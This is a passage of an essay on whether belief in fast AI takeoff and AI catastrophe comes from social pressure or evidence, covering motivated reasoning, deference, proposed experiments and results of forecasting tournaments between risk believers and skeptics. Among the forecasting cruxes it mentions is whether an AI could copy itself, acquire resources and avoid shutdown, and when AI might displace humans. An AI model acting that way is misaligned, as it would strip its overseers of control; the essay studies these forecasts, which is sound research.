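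Missing counterarguments have mattered in the debate over takeoff speed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody should have been very confident of a fast takeoff in the early or mid-2000s. Supporters of the fast-takeoff view had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slow one, and a number of people became more sympathetic to a slow takeoff when other writers later published such arguments. Someone who checked each published step in 2005 might have found no error and still ended up too confident, because nobody had written those counterarguments yet.

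### A good argument from a motivated source

Motives create a further difficulty. People who badly want to support a conclusion search longer for arguments, discard the weak ones and polish the rest. They will sometimes find a persuasive argument for a false claim. A persuasive argument can therefore have two causes:

**truth of the claim → persuasive argument ← motive to find one**

In his post, Yudkowsky also uses dice to explain what happens when two arrows meet like this. If someone rolls two dice and tells you that the first shows 6, you learn nothing about the second. But if you already know that they add up to 7, you can work out that the second shows 1. Similarly, you may learn nothing about whether a claim is true from the speaker's motive alone. Once you have heard a persuasive argument for the claim, the motive becomes informative, because it could also explain why the argument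 exists.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a source's motives can matter. Suppose you consider 1,000 claims, each with a prior probability of 5 percent, so that about 50 are true. You would hear a convincing argument for 90 percent of the true claims, which is 45. Of the 950 false claims, you would hear one for 5 percent (about 48) if the sources are impartial and 30 percent (285) if they are motivated. The probability that a convincingly argued claim is true is therefore 49 percent (45 out of about 93) with impartial sources and 14 percent (45 out of 330) with motivated ones.

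Fourteen percent is still almost three times the prior of 5 percent, so a listener who dismisses a motivated source ignores evidence. The argument would provide no evidence, and the debunking would be complete, only if the source were equally likely to produce it whether the claim was true or false. If that probability were 0.9 in both cases, for example, the listener would stay at 5 percent.

Checking an argument makes its source matter less. The table shows the same example, assuming your checks catch some of the convincing arguments for false claims and never reject arguments for true ones.

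| Share of faulty arguments you detect | Impartial source | Motivated source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% |

The source becomes irrelevant only if you detect every fault. A physicist at Los Alamos could come close to this, but a newcomer to the takeoff debate is probably nearer the top row. She can do better without becoming an expert, because critics such as Hanson and Thorstad have already looked for faults. An argument that has survived hostile readers deserves more trust than one that only friends have read. The same numbers apply when an AI company argues against regulation by claiming that any takeoff will be slow. Its lawyers and economists have a motive to find a good argument, so she should ask who has tried to refute it.

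### Whether good reasons make social causes irrelevant

Philosophers and sociologists of science have long disagreed about when to look for social causes of belief. The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that sociologists should explain a belief only if its rational merits don't already explain it. By this rule, we don't need a sociological theory of why chemists accept the periodic table, but we might need one for why some scientists rejected good evidence. The sociologist David Bloor had argued a year earlier, in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones. He also required sociologists to apply this method to themselves.

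Laudan's rule works best once people agree on which reasons are good. They don't agree in the dispute about a hard takeoff, because estimates of the returns on research fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. A believer who follows the rule would credit herself with reasons and look for social causes only for skeptics' views, while a skeptic would do the reverse. Both would be close to Bulverism, although Laudan didn't intend this. Under Bloor's rule, each would also have to look for social causes on their own side.

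But explaining all beliefs by the same kinds of cause doesn't make them all equally well supported. When Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter in 1610, he named them after the Medici family, whose patronage he wanted. He had a social motive for announcing something spectacular, but he had also seen points of light through his telescope that changed position around the planet from night to night. A historian can count both the motive and the observations as causes of his announcement, but only the observations depended on the moons being there. Similarly, Carla's friends may have aroused her interest and made the belief attractive, while measurements of AI research may have determined how confident she became.

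### Trusting informed peers

Nathan Ballantyne observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) that most of what we believe comes from the word of others. If we rejected every belief with a social origin, we would have to reject most of geography and medicine. Relying on other people is compatible with relying on evidence, as long as their opinions depend on the facts.

Suppose Carla wants to know whether automated researchers could make progress without much more computing power. She can't judge this herself, so she asks her friend Elif, who trains AI models for a living and thinks they could. Carla's belief has a social cause, because a different friend might have told her something else, but it may also have evidential support. If people with Elif's experience have a 0.6 probability of holding her opinion if it is right and a 0.3 probability if it is wrong, the likelihood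 ratio is 2. If Carla's credence was 0.2, it should rise to about 0.33. Their friendship doesn't lower the ratio unless it affected what Elif said or led Carla to choose her over equally informed people who disagree.

If Elif then explains her reasons and Carla can check them fully, Elif's opinion adds little further evidence. If Carla updated on the opinion and then just as strongly on the reasons behind it, she would be counting the same evidence twice. If she can check only half of the reasons, the opinion is still some evidence about the rest.

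Such deference can be hard to see when people present borrowed conclusions as their own reasoning. In *The problem of graceful deference*, a researcher recalls explaining, in about 2016, why they worked on decision theory, the study of rational choice. They gave a technical account of how it would help people understand and control an AI's values, but now wish they had said they worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did. The technical account may have been correct, but a listener who had already counted Yudkowsky's opinion would have counted the researcher's as a second, independent one.

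## Tests on which the explanations disagree

Carla could end up with the same credence in a hard takeoff whether she was swayed by a friend's approval or by the friend's expertise. To find out which it was, we need situations in which the two would have different effects. The table lists six such tests. It separates signalling from isolation because a remedy that would change Dana's mind in London might not change it in the village.

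| Test | If the belief comes from signalling | If it comes from isolation | If it comes from evidence | What could mislead us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give outsiders the arguments without the group | Few people change their minds, since nobody rewards them for it | Many change their minds after hearing one side, then change back after hearing objections | Good arguments persuade more people than bad ones, even alongside objections | A self-selected audience, a charming speaker, pressure to agree |
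| Follow people who join or leave the group | Belief grows after the group accepts them and fades after they leave | Belief changes once new contacts supply new arguments | The change of mind usually comes first | People choose like-minded company, and the same news reaches everyone |
| Confirm or refute a premise they named | Credence stays put until the group moves | Credence moves once the news reaches them | Credence moves promptly, by roughly the amount they predicted | The premise mattered little, or they already expected the result |
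| Compare private with public statements, and words with costly acts | Confidence falls when nobody is watching or when mistakes are expensive | Words and acts match | Words and acts match | Sincere signallers, and costly acts that are themselves signals |
| Measure disagreement inside the group | Members agree on beliefs that mark membership and differ on others that are equally uncertain | Members agree wherever they share sources | Members differ about as much as the evidence allows | Dissenters may have left |
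| Score forecasts by group | Errors lean in the direction the group rewards | Errors cluster in subjects that outsiders know better | Members are at least as accurate as equally skilled outsiders | Few questions, late answers, differences in skill |

The tests work equally well on disbelief. If the economists in a department find a hard takeoff ridiculous, signalling predicts that some of them will report a higher credence in it when their colleagues can't see their answers.

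### Outsiders and newcomers

Taking an argument out of its usual group may not remove social pressure. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard by Soares, the president of MIRI. He argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction, discussed counterarguments with Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. The survey was anonymous, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, and only 89 of about 180 people completed both questionnaires. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report a higher risk afterwards. If estimates rose, the cause could be sound arguments, a wish to agree with the speaker, or hearing mostly from one person.

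A control argument helps to separate these causes. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public read one of eleven arguments and estimated, before and after, the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempower humanity. The control argument was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. If people change their estimates as much after reading about music as after reading about extinction, they are probably responding to the experiment itself. The choice of objections matters too. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. Without counterarguments, most people's estimates stayed the same, and slightly more people raised theirs than lowered them. A test for isolation would therefore need at least three versions: the case alone, the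 case with the best objections, and the case with objections and replies.

People who join or leave a group are harder to learn from, because they choose their company. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight, so an observer could mistakenly conclude that one friend had influenced the other. Similarly, a taste for abstract argument might lead someone both to befriend rationalists and to accept the case for an intelligence explosion. Shared surroundings cause a similar problem. The release of ChatGPT probably both sent some people to LessWrong and raised their credence in a hard takeoff. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010), Shalizi and Thomas show that separating the choice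 of similar friends, the influence of friends and the effects of personal traits generally requires strong assumptions.

Knowing the order of events helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. Carla might join a group in March because she is already becoming interested in AI, and reach a firm belief in June that she would have reached anyway. A lottery would give better evidence. Suppose a course on AI risk admits 100 of its 200 qualified applicants at random. The winners and losers should be alike on average, so a later difference in belief would show the effect of the course. But the course provides both arguments and company. If the organisers also sent the reading list to the losers, and most of them read it, the remaining difference would come mainly from the company and the discussions.

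### Premises and loyalties

Suppose Carla has a credence of 0.4 in a hard takeoff and says that much depends on whether automated researchers could make progress without more compute. She gives an upcoming trial an even chance of showing that they could. If it does, she will move to 0.6, and otherwise to 0.2. These numbers fit together:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

If she said instead that success would raise her credence to 0.6 and failure would leave it at 0.4, her expected credence after the trial would be 0.5, so her credence should already be 0.5. A person who treats favourable results as evidence and excuses unfavourable ones makes this mistake, and we can catch it before the trial.

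The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, has collected conditional estimates of this kind. It interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would substantially change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how probable each event was and how much it would change their minds. FRI suggests checking, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

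Even when people update their beliefs promptly, the cause can be social. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, both believers and skeptics treated a change of mind among their peers as highly informative. We would expect this if they were signalling, but it is also reasonable if their peers know something they don't. We could separate the two explanations by comparing how much people update when peers explain why they changed their minds with how much they update when peers only announce the change.

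Researchers could also look for loyalty by using new issues. The Cultural Cognition Project distinguishes people who judge evidence by their group's outlook from people who judge it by what they already believe. These two ways of judging evidence should produce different reactions to an issue so new that nobody has a settled view. Researchers could show rationalists and economists an unfamiliar technical result before any prominent member of either group has commented on it. If the groups already differed, the cause could be loyalty, or it could be the different pictures of technological change that they learned in their fields.

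### Privacy, cost and disagreement

In *Enhancing Our Truth Orientation*, Hanson (2009) compares beliefs to clothes, which we choose for warmth in harsh weather and for looks in mild weather. If he is right, a signalling belief should weaken as the personal stakes rise. For example, a student deciding whether to begin ten years of medical training has more reason to be accurate about takeoff than a student who only discusses it at parties.

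A gap between public and private answers would be good evidence of insincere signalling, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence against signalling, because Funkhouser's signallers believe what they say. In politics, too, insincerity seems to explain only part of the bias in survey answers. Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies put its share at about a quarter, according to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. Paying people for accuracy can also mislead researchers. *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of this evidence, argues that partisans often use factual beliefs as interchangeable justifications for a stable allegiance. When a belief would lose them money, they may drop it and keep the allegiance. Likewise, a rationalist who lowers his estimate for money may keep giving to the same causes and trusting the same people.

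Costly acts can also be ambiguous evidence. A researcher who publicly resigns from a laboratory may give up a large salary but gain many admirers, whereas a private decision about pension contributions wins no admiration. The act must also follow from the belief. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.3 to a hard takeoff within twenty years still thinks it more likely that there won't be one, so she can sensibly save for retirement.

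Rationalists might agree closely about takeoff speed because the evidence is strong, because they read the same essays, or because dissent is embarrassing. We could check whether this agreement is unusual by comparing it with their agreement on an equally uncertain question that nobody uses to signal group membership, such as the price of fusion power in 2045. If they agreed far more about takeoff, an anonymous survey could help distinguish embarrassment from shared reading. However, close agreement may also mean that dissenters have left. Wide disagreement doesn't rule out signalling either, since some communities admire clever contrarians.

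Forecasts are easier to score, but comparing groups is still difficult. For its 75 questions, FRI interviewed and surveyed only experts who worried about AI and superforecasters who mostly didn't, so it could not separate the effect of their opinions from that of forecasting skill or professional training. The answers to questions about AI also tend to be correlated. If twenty questions depend on whether language models keep improving, a group that is right about the models may get all twenty right, which is little more informative than getting one right.

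Many of the relevant questions will also resolve too late to be useful. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes scoring top forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments. This gives results quickly, but forecasters who share a mistake could still predict one another well. The scores would be more useful for detecting social influence if researchers compared questions where a group rewards a particular answer with questions where it doesn't.

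### Why many observations decide little

If a believer and a skeptic debate for weeks and neither moves towards the other, that is only weak evidence that their beliefs are mainly social. For illustration, suppose this outcome has a probability of 0.8 if their beliefs are mainly social, and 0.6 if their beliefs are mainly evidential but they began with different priors. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so an observer who began with even odds should raise their credence in the social explanation only from 0.5 to 0.57.

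Two people can respond to an argument in exactly the same way and end up further apart, so the figure of 0.6 may not be as high as it seems. Suppose Carla begins with a credence of 0.5 and an economist begins with 0.01, and both hear an argument and give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Carla rises to 0.75 and the economist to 0.03. The gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to 72, although neither ignored the argument.

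People may also disagree about which sources to trust. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* reviews research on why Americans divide along party lines over climate change. It concludes that the findings fit two explanations equally well. People may be rejecting unwelcome facts, or they may be trying to be accurate but disagreeing about what counts as credible evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, warn that the standard study designs in this field often undermine causal conclusions.

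Other outcomes would be much more informative. Suppose the members of a group all name the same premise as their crux, meaning that they would change their minds if it were false, and an experiment then refutes it. For months their credence in a hard takeoff hardly changes. Then an admired member announces, without giving reasons, that she no longer expects one, and most of the others lower their credence within a week. If this sequence has a probability of 0.5 under the social explanation and 0.05 under the evidential one, the likelihood ratio is 10. An observer who began with even odds would now give the social explanation a probability of 0.91. Eight independent failures to converge would provide about as much evidence, since 1.33^8 is about 10, but eight debates between the same few people would not be independent.

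A likelihood ratio can also be large without favouring either explanation. Kestin and Soares report a ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall change in their audience's estimates. It compares the observed tendency to move upwards with the hypothesis that upward and downward moves were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the event raised estimates, but it doesn't show whether argument or social pressure raised them. If both would probably have raised estimates, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

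*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2024) describes an experiment in which motivated reasoning and ordinary updating lead to different results. A participant first estimates some quantity, choosing a number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that may not be truthful then tells her that the answer is higher than her number. Because she considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, the message gives her no evidence about whether the source is truthful. If she trusts the source more when its message suits her politics, something other than ordinary updating is affecting her judgement.

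Researchers could adapt this design by asking Carla how much AI sped up programmers in an unpublished trial. If she consistently trusted messages saying "more than you think" and doubted messages saying "less", she would appear to want a particular answer. Dana in the village might show no such preference, because one-sided reading could distort her estimate without giving her a reason to favour either message. But such a preference wouldn't show that Carla's motive was social, since the hope that AI will cure her illness could have the same effect.

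### Mixed causes and an experiment to measure them

People may encounter an argument for social reasons and still accept it because it convinces them. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 rationalists have studied the case for an intelligence explosion, compared with 30 out of 1,000 accountants. In both groups, 40 percent of those who studied it accept it, and nobody else does. The rationalists then have 240 believers and the accountants have 12. This difference arises entirely because more rationalists studied the argument, yet the argument convinced all 252 believers.

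To learn why people accept the argument, a critic should therefore compare the two rates of 40 percent rather than the 240 and the 12. Even if the rates differed, the cause could be unclear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with safety research and how various arguments changed their views. If the experts who know the arguments best are also the most worried, the arguments may have convinced them, or they may have read the arguments because they were already worried.

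One person can also have both social and evidential reasons. In *Book Review*, his 2019 discussion of a book about the rationalists, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave four reasons for growing closer to their community. Its members had proved to be friends during an online controversy about him, and he admired the blogger Scott Alexander. Advances in machine learning had also persuaded him that human-level AI within our lifetimes was a real possibility, and AI risk researchers had begun to publish papers that interested him. He recognised that the controversy provided no information about dangerous AI, and he still didn't know whether the risk was worth worrying about. By his own account, friendship affected his loyalties more than his beliefs about AI. A commenter objected that he had given better reasons for joining a social club than for joining an intellectual movement.

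To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers can vary the group's position and the argument separately. David Rand and Ben Tappin describe a two-by-two experiment that did this in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). More than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden saw their leader's position on a policy, an argument against that position, both, or neither, and then gave their own opinion. This design shows how far the leader's position and the argument each move people, and whether loyalty makes people less receptive to argument. In this experiment loyalty did not make them less receptive, and Brailey and Kelly (2024) confirmed the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*.

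Researchers could recruit people who have never considered hard takeoff and randomly assign half to a discussion group whose members expect one, and half to a group that meets equally often to discuss something else. Within each group, half would read a strong argument for a hard takeoff and half a weak version of it. The weak version might contain a planted error, such as a miscalculation that puts the returns on AI research above the threshold for acceleration. A believer and a skeptic could check beforehand that the two versions differ in quality. The table shows invented final credences for participants who began with an average of 10 percent.

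| | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral group | 10% | 18% |
| Believing group | 16% | 34% |

The strong argument raises credence by 24 points in the believing group. Without the believing group, the argument raises it by 8 points, and without the strong argument, the group raises it by 6. The other 10 points appear only when the two are combined. The social share of the increase ranges from 25 to 67 percent depending on how we count those 10 points, so a single figure would be arbitrary. The extra points might mean that the group encouraged people to study the argument carefully, which would fit the evidential explanation. If the group had raised credence just as much with the faulty argument, uncritical acceptance would be more likely.

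Such an experiment would probably understate the group's influence, because a few weeks with strangers can't reproduce years of friendship or a career that depends on a community's good opinion.

### A procedure for a critic and one believer

A critic who suspects that Carla's belief is social can't randomly assign her friends, but he can learn a lot by talking to her. He should first state her case in his own words until she agrees he has it right. Aaronson praised the journalist Tom Chivers, whose book he reviewed, for repeating complicated arguments back correctly before attacking them. The critic should also ask what he has left out. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, believers and skeptics summarised each other's arguments, and a commenter noticed that the skeptics had omitted the first point in the believers' own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

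Next, the critic should ask Carla for her crux. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by a misinformation researcher, explains that a fair test of motivated reasoning has to begin with what each person cares about, since people may readily give up beliefs they see no need to defend. If Carla isn't sure what her crux is, the critic can use a technique from *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* and put his own probabilities into her model. Suppose they each estimate the probability of three steps, assuming for each step that the earlier ones have happened.

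| | Carla | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Progress then accelerates on its own | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| It reaches superintelligence within months | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Replacing only Carla's 0.6 with the critic's 0.2 lowers her total from 0.24 to 0.08, which removes most of the difference. They should therefore discuss whether progress would accelerate before the other two steps.

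They should then agree on what would count as evidence before either of them sees it. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes how opposing scientists can design decisive tests together. Carla and the critic need to choose an observation, a date and a judge, and write down how much each of them would change their probability after each result. The observation should be reasonably likely as well as important. If Carla would go from 0.4 to 0.9 after an event that she gives a 1 percent chance, her expected change is only about 0.01, compared with 0.2 for the trial of automated researchers. Both should still expect to disagree afterwards because, as FRI points out, if a single question could close most of a large gap, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

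The critic should answer the same questions about his own view, including who would be disappointed if he changed his mind. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. In 2016 two of his colleagues in Gothenburg dismissed the arguments that superintelligence might arrive by 2100 as showing a "mere logical possibility", and assumed it was out of reach until someone demonstrated otherwise. Häggström imagined an opponent who assumed it was within reach until someone proved there was an insurmountable obstacle. Each places the whole burden of proof on the other side. If the critic wants Carla to lower her credence if the trial fails, he should be able to say how much he would raise his own if it succeeds.

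## What happens when believers and skeptics exchange arguments

Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly exposed believers and skeptics to each other's arguments and recorded whether anyone changed their mind. Most of these studies asked about catastrophe from AI, so "believers" are people who assign it a substantial probability, usually by 2100, and "skeptics" are people who assign it a very low one. Takeoff speed comes up only among the reasons for those estimates, although some participants disagreed about it a great deal.

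### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 and 2.13 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track records don't show which group to trust either.

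Some readers and participants blamed the quality of the debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes several of them. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant reported that his team wrote fewer comments as the months went by. Peter McCluskey, who also took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI advances were hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed when he met them.

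McCluskey describes having been in an epistemic bubble that left him unable to defend his view to outsiders, but he doesn't report changing that view after hearing theirs. If the complaints about the debate are right, few people in the tournament seriously considered the other side's case, so it provides little evidence about why either group believed what it did.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

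FRI designed its next project to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. It reported the results in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 believers were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected each to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. To find them, FRI started with people recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then searched more widely, including within the effective altruism community.

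This recruitment limits what the results can show. The believers came largely from the network that critics accuse of groupthink, so they are the right people to study, but someone who reached the same view alone might have behaved differently. FRI also wanted believers who could present their case clearly, and the skeptics had already been through one long tournament, so people who are easily persuaded were less likely to take part.

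FRI paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median believer 31. They argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with one member of the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy arguing that this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching course of skeptical reading for the believers. The project therefore tested whether the skeptics lacked information better than it tested whether the believers did.

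Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below a trillion dollars a year for a million years.

| | Believers, start | Believers, end | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
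| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

Six believers lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Five skeptics raised theirs, not counting one who was only correcting a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The skeptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it is doubtful that the skeptics as a group moved towards the believers.

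The believers' reasons for changing their estimates make the convergence look even smaller. Three of the six who changed cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk, which had grown quickly after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One had thought harder about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to a non-catastrophic AI takeover, and the last gave no reason. At most two or three of the six changes could have come from anything the skeptics said.

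One of these changes is hard to explain as conformity. A believer went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because public concern had grown, culminating in a statement by most of the field's leading figures. Someone who wanted to match the opinions of prominent people would have become more worried after that statement, but this person became less worried because it made a coordinated slowdown more likely. That is how someone would behave if they were using new facts to update a model of the risk, though it is only one case.

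Percentage points also exaggerate how differently the two sides behaved. If we treat each median as one person, the believer went from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 1 to 4, as if they had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.33 against a catastrophe. The skeptic's rise from 0.10 to 0.12 percent corresponds to a ratio of 1.2 in favour of one. Both moves are small and similar in size. To reach the believer's 20 percent, the skeptic would still need evidence with a ratio of about 208, equivalent to nearly eight independent observations with a ratio of 2 each.

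Scholars who argue about other subjects don't usually convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent that they had not, and about 41 percent that the answer was complicated, often because both theories had become more refined. Many of them had run new studies together, whereas FRI's participants worked mostly with arguments that had been in print for years. The small convergence in FRI's project therefore favours the social explanation only slightly.

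### Four possible reasons for the deadlock

One of FRI's four hypotheses about why the disagreement lasts was that the two groups had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against it. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and most of what the believers attributed to the skeptics matched what the skeptics wrote: many things would have to go wrong in a short time, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics described the believers' arguments nearly as well. Seven skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the believers, six were satisfied and three were not. Some people on both sides still felt misunderstood.

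This counts against isolation as the reason these particular people disagree. If the skeptics had doubted the danger only because they had never heard the case for it, 80 hours should have made a visible difference. The result doesn't count against signalling, because a person can state an opponent's argument perfectly and still have a motive to reject it. One skeptic gave a social explanation, complaining that the believers spend too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". He or she listed this among the reasons to expect a lower risk, but it is at best a reason to trust the believers' judgement less.

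The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. Participants and staff collected about 250 ideas for cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents had estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and they could expect the answer to narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5 percent.

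Part of that figure follows from the arithmetic of low probabilities rather than from closed minds. A skeptic at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to any event that would raise her estimate to 1 percent. Anyone's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, and a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already accounts for her full 0.1 percent.

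Individual participants also said they would change their minds more than the 5 percent suggests. For at least half of each group, FRI found a question that was 5 to 10 percent as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a believer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of some other event at 20 percent. If that event happens, her estimate of the risk falls to 6.2 percent, and otherwise it rises to 29.7 percent. But news that would move one group often would not move the other. The questions that would move believers mostly concerned research on making AI safe, while skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

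The two groups could draw different conclusions from the same event. If an AI "resists being shut down" by 2030, a believer might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a laboratory test that only technically meets the wording. They would then update by different amounts, even though neither ignored any evidence. People argue constantly about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, but these turned out to be weak cruxes.

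Both groups named observations that would change their minds, as the evidential explanation predicts, but most of the questions resolve only in 2030.

#### Where the groups agree, and a gap of four centuries

The third hypothesis, that the groups differ in their long-term expectations, had much more support. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median believer gave 88 percent. Their forecasts were also close for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The believers gave a 40 percent chance that at least one of these would happen, and the skeptics gave 30 percent.

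FRI then asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The believers' median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

The skeptics accepted that AI would very probably outdo people at nearly all cognitive work this century, but they didn't expect it to run the world until about 2450, some 350 years later. This is the project's most relevant result for a hard takeoff. Some skeptics thought a long tail of tasks would still need humans, or that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage. Rosenberg and colleagues' list of the main sources of disagreement begins with how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in all relevant fields. But the 2450 date is a forecast of when AI will gain power, and we can't infer from it how fast the skeptics expect AI's abilities to improve.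 A superintelligence could arrive within weeks and remain under human control for centuries. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the skeptics' views on superintelligence among the questions it has yet to answer properly.

The agreement also makes one social explanation of disbelief less likely. If the skeptics had dismissed AI risk to look sober, they would have had little reason to put a 30 percent chance on disaster within a thousand years. Several said their own estimates were worryingly high, and one called a 1 percent risk high. The strict definition of an existential catastrophe also explains part of the gap, but not most of it. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were 32 percent for believers and 1 percent for skeptics.

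#### Different pictures of the world

The fourth hypothesis is that the dispute about AI rests on broader differences in outlook. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the believers started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, adds that skeptics consider the world more resilient and that the two groups disagree about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate.

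Believers also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this difference means. One pointed out that it reflects a general outlook only if believers trust long arguments on other subjects too. If they make an exception for AI, they may be defending an idea they are attached to. Another thought the difference follows from what believers expect. Nothing like a superintelligence has ever existed, so skeptics can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to rely on theory.

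A third reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the believers. The reader wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is suspect if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. The same reader thought the two sides had unequal motives, because people in AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. Superforecasters do have a reputation for judgement at stake, so the difference is smaller than this suggests, but the point about motives is reasonable. It would be stronger if the believers had refused to change their estimates, but six of them lowered theirs.

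The first reader's question can be tested. FRI would like to know whether the same people trust long arguments in other debates, and whether people who do so forecast better or worse. It also noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered more of their email, and some early reviewers guessed that the believers were more open to new experience. If such differences in temperament explain the gap, neither a community's rewards nor its arguments would be the main cause, although temperament might determine which community a person joins.

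### Whether one's peers would change their minds

Both groups treated a change of mind among their own peers as highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues say this could be normative influence, where people defer to their peers, or informational influence, where people infer that surprising news must have come to light. They think informational influence is more likely, but leave it to future research to distinguish the two.

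Suppose Carla's credence in a catastrophe is 0.20. She thinks there is a 25 percent chance that her friends will have halved their estimates by 2030. If they do, she expects her own credence to be 0.11, and if they don't, 0.23. Carla could give these answers for several reasons. She may want to agree with her friends. She may respect their judgement and treat their change of mind as expert testimony. Or she may never defer to anyone, but expect that whatever changed her friends' minds would be widely reported and would change hers too.

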